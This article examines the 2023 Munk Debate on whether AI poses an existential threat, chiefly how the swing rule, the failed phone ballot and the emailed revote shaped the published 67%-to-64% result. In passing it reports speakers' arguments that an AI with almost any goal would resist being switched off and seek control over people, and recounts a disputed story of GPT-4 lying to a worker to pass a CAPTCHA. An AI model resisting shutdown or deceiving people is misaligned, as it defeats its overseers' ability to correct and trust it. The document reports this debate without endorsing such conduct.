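# The audience votes at the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI is an existential threat

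## The debate and the rule for choosing a winner

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated in Toronto whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity's existence. The audience voted on the question before and after the debate. The share who saw such a threat fell from 67% to 64%, and the organisers declared that the two speakers who argued against the threat had won, though most voters still disagreed with them.

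The event was part of the Munk Debates, a series of public debates on big political and social questions held about twice a year, nearly always in Toronto. Peter Munk, the industrialist who founded the mining company Barrick Gold, and Rudyard Griffiths, a Canadian writer and broadcaster, started the series in 2008. The Aurea Foundation, a charity that Munk and his wife Melanie set up in 2006, runs it. However, Munk Debates' *Championing civil and substantive public debate* now calls the series a programme of the Centre for Civic Engagement and lists Aurea and more than 4,700 individual donors as funders.

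Anyone can buy a ticket, which comes with a vote. According to blogTO's *Munk Debates* (2009), a $20 ticket that year included a vote on the resolution (the sentence under debate) and entry to a reception afterwards. So the voters are people who chose to pay to attend a debate.

Griffiths organises the debates and moderates most of them. In 2023 he also interviewed all four speakers beforehand, but he had no say in who won. Karl von Wendt, in the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), thought Griffiths moderated very professionally and, if anything, leaned towards believing in the threat. Von Wendt said he wanted the believers to win, but he did not blame Griffiths for their loss.

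The debate's timing helps explain its topic. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT less than seven months before the debate. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, many leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction. One of the four speakers had led the campaign for the pause, and another had signed the May statement.

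The debate took place at Roy Thomson Hall, Toronto's main concert hall, and was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a short rebuttal. After about 40 minutes of open discussion, each speaker gave a closing statement.

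Griffiths told one of the speakers that the organisers had deliberately chosen the word "existential" to set a high bar. He took it to mean either the end of human civilisation or damage so deep that civilisation never returns to its earlier course. The resolution contains no definition, date or probability, and the speakers did not all read it the same way.

### The four speakers

Before the debate, Griffiths recorded interviews for The Hub, a Canadian online news outlet where he was executive director. These interviews are the best guide to what each speaker meant to argue.

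Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, spoke for the resolution (the pro side). He is president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the pause letter. He argued that intelligence gives power, so people could lose control to machines much smarter than themselves, and he pointed out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had expected this as early as 1951. Tegmark saw three ways this could end in extinction. First, an AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that does not match human goals, much as people have wiped out species by cutting down rainforest for money, with no ill will toward the animals. Second, someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of an obedient superintelligence. Third, even if no one meant harm, companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that refuse,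 until people are neither in charge nor economically useful. Tegmark thought this competition was the most obvious of the three dangers and was surprised at how little people discussed it.

His partner was Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who founded the AI institute Mila. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio's main worry was that many people would have easy access to AI that is smarter than humans. He argued that some of them would almost certainly give it instructions that lead to catastrophe, out of malice or because they misunderstand it.

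Bengio also argued that AI could be dangerous without a bad actor. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal otherwise. That may require controlling its surroundings, including people. He linked this to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to do what its makers intend. He did not think GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was dangerous in itself, and he did not claim to know when smarter machines would arrive. He would have worried even if they were 20 years away, because the world had done so little about climate change in several decades.

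LeCun, Bengio's fellow prizewinner, was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He spoke against the resolution, arguing that AI safety was an engineering problem. He compared human-level AI in 2023 to the turbojet in 1930, when nobody could have said how to make one safe because nobody had built one. He said engineers would build human-level AI step by step, rather than have it appear suddenly and run out of control. They would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could test in isolation and turn off. If they could not make it safe, they would not build it, just as people in the 1950s had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. LeCun also denied that intelligent machines would seek power. He said evolution gave the drive to dominate to social species such as humans and baboons, but not to orangutans.

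The other con speaker was Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She had argued this side before on the series' podcast, against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, when the motion called the quest for true AI one of the great existential risks of the time. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced that episode. In 2023 she argued that AI systems are tools that people use and have no desires or agency. She accepted that they could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but thought none of this came close to killing off humanity. She said societies have many layers of institutions and technology that protect them from sudden shocks. She also thought talk of extinction was itself harmful because it distorted how people think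 about AI and put its benefits at risk.

Mitchell blamed some of the alarm on careless reporting. Her example was the story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to them to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. She looked into it and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that the model had no access to the web.

The two sides were closer on some points than the resolution suggests. Griffiths asked all four which of the opposing arguments they took most seriously, and Mitchell answered that a bad actor using AI was the only plausible scenario. Bengio had begun with roughly the same scenario. The two sides disagreed about whether AI gives a bad actor anything new. Tegmark thought it would, because an AI that does a year of research in hours could design a weapon that would take people far longer to develop. Mitchell did not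 believe that AI would add a new and incredibly powerful means of destruction, and thought any attacker would still have to get through all of society's defences. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He gave the example of social media, where AI does much of the work of finding and removing terrorist propaganda.

The debaters partly talked past each other on whether a machine could become dangerous without anyone intending it. Bengio's argument assumes only that the machine has a goal and can plan, not that it has a drive to dominate, so LeCun's example of orangutans does little to answer it. LeCun's claim about gradual engineering is a better reply, because a gradual process gives people many chances to notice a problem and stop. But that helps only if they do stop, and Tegmark complained that commercial pressure had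 already led companies to ignore the old warnings against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code.

LeCun also conceded that if simply enlarging systems like ChatGPT could produce human-level intelligence, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe". He did not believe it could, and he bet that more controllable designs would replace such systems within five years, by mid-2028. He had his own design in mind, but admitted that nobody had built it and that he did not know whether it would work.

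LeCun and Mitchell opposed the resolution for different reasons. LeCun expected people to eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, and to do so safely. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable or autonomous enough to replace people. A listener could vote against the resolution for either reason, and the ballot would not show which.

### How the audience picks the winner

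A Munk Debate has no panel of judges. The result comes from the audience, in five steps:

1. Before the speeches, audience members vote for or against the resolution. This is the opening vote.
2. They answer a second question, on whether they might change their vote because of what they hear. This openness question gives the speakers an idea of how many votes are in play, but it does not count towards the result.
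3. The speakers debate.
4. The audience votes again on the same resolution. This is the closing vote.
5. The organisers subtract the pro share in the opening vote from the pro share in the closing vote. If the difference, called the swing, is above zero, the pro side wins. If it is below zero, the con side wins. A swing of exactly zero is a draw, as happened in 2010 after a debate on whether it is better to get sick in the United States than in Canada.

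At the debate of 30 November 2022, for example, the journalist Matt Taibbi and the author Douglas Murray spoke for the resolution "don't trust mainstream media", and Malcolm Gladwell of *The New Yorker* and Michelle Goldberg of *The New York Times* spoke against it. The Hub reported that 48% of the audience agreed with the resolution before the debate and 67% afterwards, so the pro side won with a swing of 19 percentage points. The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, reported the same result as a fall from 52% to 33% in the share who thought the mainstream media deserved trust.

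The organisers write the swing in percentage points with a percent sign ("19%" in Munk Debates' *Mainstream Media Debate*, 2022), which is easy to misread. In *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada*, Taibbi wrote that he and Murray had moved the vote by 39%, which is correct only as a relative increase, since 19 points is a little under 40% of the 48% they started with. The win was neither the most decisive in the history of the series, as Taibbi called it, nor the largest gain, as The Varsity did. The con side gained 22 points in an April 2016 debate on refugees, according to Munk Debates' *Global Refugee Crisis Debate*, and a 2013 debate on whether men are obsolete produced a swing of 28 points.

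Taibbi and Murray would also have won under an ordinary majority rule, since two-thirds of the audience agreed with them at the end. Newt Gingrich and Laura Ingraham, who argued at Roy Thomson Hall in September 2016 that Donald Trump could make America great again, would have lost under that rule. Griffiths announced at the start that 14% of the audience agreed with them and 86% disagreed, according to the published transcript, Munk Debates' *Can Donald Trump Make America Great Again*. On the openness question, 46% said they could change their minds. After the debate, 20% agreed and 80% disagreed. In a press release that night, Munk Debates' *Newt Gingrich & Laura Ingraham "Trump" Robert Reich & Jennifer Granholm* (2016), the organisers announced a "surprise victory" for Trump's defenders, with a swing of six points.

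A majority rule would have been worse for that debate, though this looks odd. Gingrich and Ingraham would have had to win over more than a third of the audience in an hour and a half, and everyone could have guessed the result from the opening vote. A rule based on the swing gives a speaker with an unpopular case a chance to win. The winner is the side that gained support between the two votes, but "won the debate" can easily sound like more than that.

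The rule favors the side that starts with less support. A side that starts with 14% of the vote can lose at most 14 points but can gain as many as 86. An article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that defending an initially unpopular position is one of the strongest predictors of victory. The debates it discusses allowed people to vote "undecided", as Open to Debate, an American series that also awards victory to the side with the biggest shift, still does. With that option, a side can win over undecided voters while its opponents keep all of theirs. The Munk figures for 2016 and 2022 divide the whole vote between two sides, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

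Bengio and Tegmark began the 2023 debate with majority support, so they could gain at most 33 points, while LeCun and Mitchell could gain up to 67. LeCun and Mitchell gained only a small fraction of that, but it was enough to win because the Munk Debates set no minimum swing. In 2011, Henry Kissinger and Fareed Zakaria won by a single point when they argued against the proposition that the 21st century will belong to China.

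## How the votes were taken, counted and reported

The audience voted by phone, scanning a QR code in their programme or on the screens in the hall to open a web page with the ballot. The most detailed account of what Griffiths told the audience is Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording. It is only a rough guide to his wording, since the software turned "Munk" into "Monk" and LeCun's first name into "John". But von Wendt, who watched the recording, described the main events the same way.

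Griffiths asked people to use their mobile connection instead of the hall's Wi-Fi, in case the Wi-Fi overloaded. He also asked them to keep the voting page open throughout the debate, presumably so they could use it again at the end.

The first result, 67% for the resolution and 33% against, came before the speeches. The answers to the openness question took longer to count. Griffiths announced after Tegmark's opening statement that 92% of the audience might change their minds.

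Griffiths later called the 92% figure extraordinary and possibly a record. It was twice the 46% at the 2016 Trump debate. Estonian Life (2022), a newspaper for Toronto's Estonian community, reported a figure of over 70% before a May 2022 debate on Russia's security interests. Von Wendt thought the 92% reflected how uncertain most people feel about AI. People who have paid to hear a debate may also feel they should say yes, but that was just as true in 2016, when fewer than half did.

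### What changed between the votes

Both votes were on the same resolution, but at the first, people had to decide for themselves what "existential" meant. After the rebuttals and before the second vote, Griffiths introduced a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *AI talk*, a 3M Health Information Systems blog post about the debate, Bostrom defines an existential risk as a danger that could end intelligent life from Earth too early, or severely and permanently damage its prospects.

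The speakers then argued about what counts as an existential threat, including whether a disaster that killed 1% of humanity would qualify. Griffiths's definition suggests that it would not. In the last closing statement, the speaker, apparently Tegmark, told the audience that they did not need to be certain, because even a small chance of such an outcome made AI an existential threat. By that standard, nearly everyone should have voted for the resolution, since even the con side called the risk negligible rather than zero.

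### The failed ballot

Griffiths then reminded the audience of the 67% and the 92% and asked them to vote again, but the voting page failed. According to Video Highlight, he remarked that nobody seemed to have had any success with it, and one person in the hall wrote afterwards that the page would not load. His earlier warning about the Wi-Fi suggests that too many phones may have been trying to connect at once, but a fault in the voting software would have looked the same to the audience.

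Griffiths tried a show of hands instead, asking people to keep the 67% in mind and raise a hand if they supported the resolution. The camera showed the people sitting behind the stage, and von Wendt counted almost a tie among them. From what Griffiths said, von Wendt also gathered that Griffiths could not see a clear majority in the rest of the hall.

Griffiths gave up on getting a result that night. He said that everyone who had bought a ticket would get a ballot by email within 24 hours and that the organisers would publish the result on their website. Until then, they would call the debate a draw.

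Under the Munk Debates' own rule, an evenly divided hall would have been a clear win for the con side, with a swing of 17 points, one of the largest in the history of the series. The show of hands is weak evidence for a swing that big. The people behind the stage were a small part of the audience, and they had to vote in front of their neighbours and a camera. The emailed ballot deserves more weight because it was private and went to ticket buyers from the whole hall.

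But the email also changed who could vote. Anyone in the hall with a working phone could take part in the opening vote, while the emailed ballot went to the people who had bought the tickets. If one person had bought four seats for a family, the family could cast four votes before the debate but perhaps only one afterwards. A ticket holder who had stayed at home could presumably vote too. People also cast their final votes at least some hours after the speeches, when they had had time to discuss the debate.

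Munk Debates published percentages but not the number of ballots, so nobody outside the organisation can tell how many people answered the email. The size of the audience is also uncertain. 3M Health Information Systems put it at about 3,000, which is probably too high, since Roy Thomson Hall has roughly 2,600 seats.

### 61% or 64%

Von Wendt published his post on 25 June, three days after the debate. He had skipped to the end of the video before watching the rest, and found a closing vote of 61% for the resolution and 39% against. That would be a six-point swing, twice the official figure.

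The figure in 3M Health Information Systems' post, which appeared after Meta released its Llama 2 model in July, probably comes from the same count. Juggy Jagannathan wrote there that the audience split 60–40 at the end. He had also rounded the opening vote, to two thirds against one third. He had listened to the debate, so he may well have taken his figure from the same video, in which case it does not confirm von Wendt's.

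Munk Debates then put a different result of 64% for and 36% against on its website. A commenter copied it under von Wendt's post. The new figures were probably public by 28 June, because Munk Debates posted a headline item that day that mentioned a change of 3 percent.

The organisers do not seem to have explained the difference. The simplest guess is that 61% was an early count of the emailed ballots and that later ballots raised the share to 64%. If so, the late voters supported the resolution more than the early ones did. If half of the ballots had arrived when the pro share stood at 61%, the other half must have been 67% in favour, the same as the opening share. If two thirds had arrived, the remaining third must have been 70% in favour. Alternatively, someone may have put a wrong number into the video.

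### Three points or 4%

The website's first version of the result had the con side winning by a "4% gain", according to a commenter who copied it out, although the difference between 67 and 64 is 3. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the week after the debate, also reports a 4% win for the con side. Munk Debates now lists the swing as -3%.

The 4% has two plausible explanations, both inferred from the numbers. One is rounding, which the commenter suggested. A published 67% could be anything from 66.5% to just under 67.5%, and a published 64% anything from 63.5% to just under 64.5%, so the true swing could be anywhere between 2 and 4 points. If the pro share fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for instance, an organiser working from the exact shares would have rounded the 3.8-point drop to 4.

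The fall has to be at least 3.5 points to round up to 4. If all the exact values that fit the published shares are equally likely, the fall is that large in only one case out of eight.

The other explanation is that someone calculated a relative change. Three points are 4.48% of 67, which rounds to 4.5%, or to 4% as a whole number. Taibbi's 39% for the 2022 media debate was also a relative change. However, this would be a strange way to describe a gain by the con side, because it measures the fraction of its support that the pro side lost. The con side's share rose from 33% to 36%, a relative gain of 9%.

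The May 2022 debate on Russia could help decide between the two. The pro side began with about 65%, according to Estonian Life, and Munk Debates' *Russia-Ukraine War Debate* lists a swing of -16%. The relative formula would put the con side's win at about 25%, so a 2022 report of that number would be good evidence for the formula. The current pages for both this debate and the AI debate use percentage points, which shows how the organisers present results now but not how they calculated them in June 2023.

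The relative formula fits the 4% better than rounding does, because rounding gives 4% only if the unrounded shares happened to have the right values. But the evidence for the formula is only two numbers, one of which comes from a speaker on the winning side. The 4% could also be a simple mistake. The con side wins under every explanation, and the published shares give a change of three points.

### Earlier mistakes

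The Munk Debates had announced a wrong result before. In November 2018, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, debated the writer David Frum on whether the future of Western politics is populist rather than liberal. After the closing vote, the organisers wrongly announced that Bannon had won over much of the audience.

The next day they withdrew this result and blamed a "technical error". They had presented the answers to the openness question as the closing vote. The audience's overall opinion had not changed, and the debate was a draw.

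Nobody in the hall caught the mistake, which is understandable. Both questions have two possible answers and produce a pair of percentages that add up to 100, so their results look alike. A big swing to Bannon would have been surprising, but the format is meant to allow for surprises.

The organisers also had to correct their first count at the next main debate, on China in May 2019. The con side won by two points in the corrected count, so a small error could have changed the winner.

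The 2018 mistake cannot explain the 61% in the early video, because the answers to the openness question in 2023 were 92% and 8%. But it shows that the first number the organisers announce may be wrong and that they correct it when they find out. This is a reason to prefer the later 64%, even without knowing where the 61% came from.

### Who won?

Griffiths discussed the debate the next day on the organisers' podcast with the political scientist Janice Gross Stein. The description of Munk Debates' *Friday Focus* (2023) lists a discussion of which arguments had the biggest impact on the audience. The emailed ballot had been out for a day at most, so no one could have had a full count when they spoke.

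The Hub treated the result mainly as a victory for the majority. Its headline, which Munk Debates (2023) reposted on 28 June, was that the Munk Debates crowd thought AI posed an existential threat, "although a few were persuaded otherwise". It added that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions.

That last claim is wrong, or at least unknowable, because three points is the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. If 13% of the audience had moved from pro to con and 10% from con to pro, the published result would have been the same. The Hub was hardly an independent observer, since Griffiths was its executive director, but its headline did not flatter the official winners. Global Nerdy reported both that a clear majority sided with Bengio and Tegmark and that LeCun and Mitchell won.

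The longest discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. Von Wendt had been convinced that Bengio and Tegmark would win easily, and he asked what had gone wrong when he saw the 61%. He knew about the failed ballot and wrote that the difference could well be a random error. But he also thought that LeCun and Mitchell had come across as quite convincing despite far weaker arguments. He thought the real shift in the hall might have been even bigger than six points.

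Von Wendt offered several explanations, which he called highly speculative. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on almost everything, while LeCun and Mitchell did not. Mitchell dismissed the idea of extinction as ungrounded speculation, which may have made LeCun, who accepted that superhuman AI was possible, look like the moderate on the stage. Von Wendt also thought Mitchell's arguments were easier to follow, because the claim that people always fear new technology is familiar, while few people have heard why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. He concluded that the pro side might do better if one of its speakers were more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his very dark predictions about AI, so that the other would seem moderate.

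All of this could be true, but the ballot had no question about why people voted as they did. Von Wendt was also explaining a shift of six points or more, and the official figure turned out to be three.

The commenters disagreed with him and with each other. One argued that Bengio and Tegmark had not really lost, because the change was so small and the most undecided people might have voted almost at random. But the same commenter thought they had missed chances. For example, when Mitchell said a superintelligent machine would obviously not misunderstand what people want, the commenter thought they could have replied that it might understand and not care.

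Another commenter suspected that the opening 67% had little to do with AI, and that the audience would have answered about the same on gene editing or nanotechnology. The commenter also guessed that listeners drift towards fifty-fifty when they hear two pairs of debaters who sound equally clever disagree. The drop from 67% to 64% fits that guess, but in the 2022 media debate the audience moved the other way, from an almost even split to 67%.

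One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, but still came away somewhat closer to Bengio's view. The con side had only made points the commenter already knew and agreed with. A listener like this could think one side argued better but move towards the other, and the Munk rule would count only the move.

Even after he learned about the 64%, von Wendt still thought the pro side had failed. In a later exchange he compared the debate to telling people that their building is on fire, and wrote that you have lost if even a few of them decide to stay. Bengio and Tegmark would have failed this test even with a small swing in their favour, because about a third of the audience would still have voted against them.

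One commenter, evidently Bengio himself, corrected the post's account of what he called "my 10 to 50% estimate". He thanked von Wendt for a very good summary and explained that the estimate was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not for an existential catastrophe. It came from a show of hands among a group of researchers at a workshop. His comment did not mention the audience vote.

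## What a three-point swing can show about persuasion

Munk Debates published only the size of each camp before and after the debate, but those figures limit how many people could have changed sides.

### How many people changed sides

If the same people voted both times, the fall in the pro share from 67% to 64% means that those who moved from pro to con outnumbered those who moved from con to pro by 3% of the audience. The total share who changed sides could have been as low as 3%, if nobody moved to pro. It could also have been as high as 69%, if all 33% who started on the con side moved to pro and 36% moved from pro to con.

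The Hub therefore gave the lowest possible number when it claimed that only 3% changed their opinions. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* made a similar mistake, writing that 92% had said they could change their minds but that "they largely didn't".

Open to Debate has better data. From 2012, when it was still called Intelligence Squared U.S., it recorded how many people moved from each position to each other one. *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 of its debates, includes one from June 2018 on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side arguing that they are began with 57% of the audience and ended one point lower. Yet 26% of its supporters switched to the other side, and 44% of its opponents switched to it. About a quarter of the whole audience changed sides, but the net change was one point. *Winning a Debate* features this debate because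 its result was odd, so a quarter is probably not typical, but it shows that many people can change sides even when the swing is small.

A table of how each person voted before and after the Toronto debate would show how many people switched sides in each direction. A reader of Econlib (2020) requested such a table after another debate.

### Could both sides have been equally persuasive?

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the result might reflect the audience's initial split rather than better arguments. If two thirds of an audience agree with a resolution, the con side has twice as many people to win over as the pro side. If 10% of each group change their minds, the pro share drops from 66.6% to 63.3%, almost exactly the result in Toronto.

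In general, let p be the pro share in the opening vote and s the share of each side that switches. The pro side loses sp and gains s(1 − p), so its share falls by:

sp − s(1 − p) = s(2p − 1)

If the same fraction of each side switched, that fraction would have to be about 9% to lower the pro share from 67% to 64%. About 6% of the audience would then have moved to con and 3% to pro.

If the same share of each side switches, the vote moves towards 50%, but the majority falls below half only if more than half of each side switches. Equal switching is therefore a poor explanation for the near tie von Wendt counted in the show of hands, because about half of each side would have had to change their minds.

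LeCun and Mitchell converted a larger fraction of the voters who initially disagreed with them than Bengio and Tegmark did only if less than about 9% of the audience switched sides in total. Above that level, Bengio and Tegmark converted the larger fraction and still lost. For example, the pro share falls by three points if 5% of pro voters and 1% of con voters switch, but also if 15% of pro voters and 21% of con voters do.

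*Winning a Debate* found this sort of reversal in six of its 88 debates, including the 2018 debate on safe spaces. In each, the official loser won over a larger proportion of both its initial opponents and the undecided voters than the winner did.

Wiblin accepted that the con side may have been more persuasive. His formula shows that the result could have occurred even if both sides were equally persuasive, but it is not evidence that they were. Von Wendt answered with his comparison to a burning building. If the case for danger is as strong as he believes, hearing it should have won votes.

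A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, had made a similar point about debates in general, asking why a position's arguments can't convince nine people for every one the other side convinces if the position deserves its 90% support. To keep their 67%, Bengio and Tegmark only had to convert con voters at about twice the rate at which they lost pro voters.

Con voters may have been hard to persuade in June 2023, because warnings about extinction had been in the news for months and many of them had presumably heard the warnings without being convinced. Some pro voters may have been hearing a serious case against the warnings for the first time. If so, the con side had more new things to tell its opponents, even if its arguments were no better.

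### Why majorities tend to lose ground

Hanson noticed the pattern after debating the economist Bryan Caplan, whose position began as the strong favourite and lost support. When another economist, Tyler Cowen, had the same experience at an Intelligence Squared debate, Hanson compiled the results of all 27 debates the organisation had held. He reported in Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate* that the side that started behind almost always gained a lot. He guessed that hearing a position get half the time in a long, prominent debate makes people see the two sides as closer to equally plausible. He concluded that a side with majority support should avoid debating, at least if it can do so without attracting attention.

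Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, used the same data but a different idea of an even contest. In his 2009 post *Debating Economics*, he argued that if the teams are evenly matched on average, a position that starts with 30% should on average end with 30%. It will sometimes gain and sometimes lose, but people should not be able to predict which way new information will move them. By this standard, a three-point fall is a small defeat for Bengio and Tegmark, though it may be a tie by Wiblin's.

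Tabarrok considered Wiblin's explanation 14 years before Wiblin did, using the same 10% figure. He objected that it would push opinion towards an even split on everything, whereas people often reach a consensus, for example that the moon is not made of blue cheese. He thought it more likely that many people who voted "undecided" were lying. The number of undecided voters fell in every debate, and he could not believe that 30% of an audience had no opinion on whether it is wrong to pay for sex.

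Wiblin also answered this objection by pointing out that a fringe view gets half the time in a debate but far less in ordinary public discussion. Audiences could therefore drift towards an even split without society doing the same. Voters who pretended to be undecided cannot explain the Toronto result, because the published shares for the two sides add up to 100%. Anyone without a view had to pick a side before the speeches.

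Later data suggest that the drift depends on the subject. In an analysis of 119 debates, Open to Debate found that popular positions tended to lose support, most clearly in debates on science and technology. In politics and economics, a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. *Winning a Debate* found that the side arguing for the motion started with at least 60% in seven debates and lost six of them. But seven debates is a small sample, and the pattern did not hold when the side arguing against the motion had the big lead.

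Bengio and Tegmark argued for a motion about technology and started with 67% of the audience vote. Judging by these debates, they were likely to lose some ground even if they argued as well as their opponents.

### Who answered the email?

The calculations so far assume that the same people voted both times. But the closing vote was taken by email, and the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. This non-response bias could have produced the whole swing even if nobody changed their mind.

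Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the resolution and 330 against. Later, 35% of the pro voters and 40% of the con voters answer the email, and they all vote as they did before. That makes about 235 pro votes and 132 con votes, so the published pro share falls from 67% to 64%. The same drop occurs at any overall response rate if con voters are about one seventh more likely to reply than pro voters.

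The bias could equally have hidden a bigger shift. If 40% of people on the pro side at the end had replied, but only 35% of people on the con side had, a published pro share of 64% would mean the real share had fallen to 61%.

If the early 61% was a partial count, con voters would have tended to answer sooner. That is a weak clue to how the people who never answered would have voted, because survey researchers sometimes assume that they resemble people who answer late. This assumption does not always hold, but if it held here, a full count would have put the pro share above 64%, and the true swing would have been smaller than three points.

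The delay before the second vote may have been an advantage. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that people leave a debate confused and favour whichever arguments they remember best, so organisers should ask them again a week or a month later. The delay in Toronto was much shorter.

### Could it be chance?

The usual way to check von Wendt's suggestion of random error is to treat the two votes as independent random samples from a large population. With 1,000 voters each time, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

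1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042

That is about four points in either direction, so chance alone could easily produce a change of three.

But the Toronto audience does not fit this model well. If everyone in the hall had voted both times, there would be no sampling error, and the three-point fall would be the actual change in their vote. The email reached only some of them, but they came from a known group of a couple of thousand people rather than a large unknown population. If 2,600 people had voted at the start and a random 1,000 of them had answered the email, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points, or 3.8 with 500 replies.

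The margin of error also depends on how many people voted both times. If the same people vote twice, a sample with too many pro voters has too many in both votes, and most of the error cancels out when the results are compared. For 1,000 randomly chosen people who all vote twice, the margin of error on the change is about 1.8 points if 9% of them switch sides and 3.1 points if a quarter do. The three-point fall would be outside the first margin and just inside the second.

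None of these margins covers non-response bias, because they all assume that the people who replied were a random sample. More replies would reduce the random error but would not remove the bias if con voters were more likely to reply.

### Votes that people did not mean

A before-and-after vote also gives people a reason to lie. Someone who wants the con side to win can vote pro before the debate and con after it, and the organisers will count them as a convert. In a full hall of 2,600, 78 such people would produce a three-point swing if nobody did the same for the pro side. There is no sign that anyone tried this in Toronto.

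Gene Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the forum's app counts only people who vote both before and after the debate. He thinks that most people vote honestly and that cheating on the two sides tends to cancel out. But partly because cheating is possible, he regards a win by less than 5% as a dead heat, though the winner still gets the prize. Fourteen of the forum's first 60 debates were that close. The con side won one of them by 2.43 points, and the forum labelled the result "open to question" because that side had published a proposal to game the vote.

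Counting only people who voted both times would have helped in Toronto, since it would have excluded everyone who voted in the hall but ignored the email. It would not have removed non-response bias entirely, because the people who voted twice might have been easier or harder to persuade than the rest of the audience.

Whether Epstein would call the AI debate a dead heat depends on what he means by a margin. The con side gained three points and the pro side lost three. If the margin is the size of that swing, it is three points, well below his limit, but if it is the gap between the two changes, it is six.

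People can also vote insincerely without trying to cheat. Caplan lost a 2013 Intelligence Squared debate defending the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". He argued on Econlib (2013) that many people had voted for it at the start only because they were fairly pro-immigration by American standards, and that they learned during the debate to take it literally. He admitted that this story was self-serving but said he had one striking piece of evidence for it, that it accurately described his own teammate.

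His explanation fits the AI debate rather well. At the opening vote, someone worried about disinformation or lost jobs could have voted pro to express general unease about AI. By the closing vote, that person had heard a definition of existential risk and an argument about whether killing 1% of humanity would count. They could have switched to con without becoming any less worried.

Sometimes people vote as a joke. The Federalist (2013) reported that support for the resolution that men are obsolete rose from 16% to 44%. The writer thought one speaker had changed the meaning of the resolution, but also saw smirking young men wearing "I voted yes" stickers beside their girlfriends.

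### How small is three points?

A three-point swing is fairly small for the Munk Debates, but not unusual. Across the 33 scored debates up to November 2026, the median swing was about six points and the average was eight. Fourteen debates had swings of three points or less, including the AI debate and two draws. The two largest swings, both 28 points, were in the 2013 debate on men and a November 2026 debate on whether liberalism has failed America.

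The three-point swing looks small next to those in the debates that Open to Debate analysed, where the winning side gained 10.3 points on average, counting only people who had picked a side. The median for science and technology debates was 15.3 points, twice the median for politics. Given the subject and an audience almost unanimously open to persuasion, one might have expected the AI debate to move more votes.

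The organisers' result pages confirm the swings for nine of the debates, including the AI debate, but the published figures contain at least one error. Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* (2016) gives the opening vote on Trump as 14% to 83%, which adds up to only 97%. Griffiths had announced 86% on the night, so the error is three points, as large as the whole swing in 2023.

The older swings are harder to compare because some opening ballots had an "undecided" option that the closing ballots lacked. In 2010, Tony Blair argued against Christopher Hitchens that religion is a force for good. According to the pollster's report, reposted by Daily Hitchens (2010), 25% of the audience agreed with Blair beforehand, 55% disagreed and 20% were undecided. Afterwards, 32% agreed and 68% disagreed. Hitchens gained 13 points and Blair seven, yet the current list of results shows Hitchens winning by 7%.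 Excluding undecided voters, Blair's share hardly changed, from 31% to 32%.

The winner of a 2014 debate on state surveillance even depends on the counting method. Radio4all reported that the pro share rose from 33% before the debate to 41% after, and the con share from 46% to 59%. At the time, the con side won with a gain of 13%. The current list shows the pro side winning by 9%, apparently because its result depends only on whether the pro share rose.

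The table below covers nine debates with a two-way vote. The opening vote for the 2015 debate comes from Pozner Online's *The West vs. Russia (The Munk Debates)* (2015) and the swing from Munk Debates' *The West VS. Russia Debate*. The last column gives the fraction of each side that, by Wiblin's formula, would have had to switch if the two sides had been equally persuasive.

| Debate | Pro before | Pro after | Swing in points | Equal switching needed |
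|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are obsolete, 2013 | 16% | 44% | +28 | 41% |
| Engage Russia, 2015 | 57% | 47% | −10 | 71% |
| Welcome refugees, 2016 | 77% | 55% | −22 | 41% |
| Trump can make America great, 2016 | 14% | 20% | +6 | 8% |
| Political correctness is progress, 2018 | 36% | 30% | −6 | Impossible |
| The future is populist, 2018 | 28% | 28% | 0 | 0% |
| Acknowledge Russia's interests, 2022 | about 65% | about 49% | −16 | 53% |
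| Don't trust mainstream media, 2022 | 48% | 67% | +19 | Impossible |
| AI is an existential threat, 2023 | 67% | 64% | −3 | 9% |

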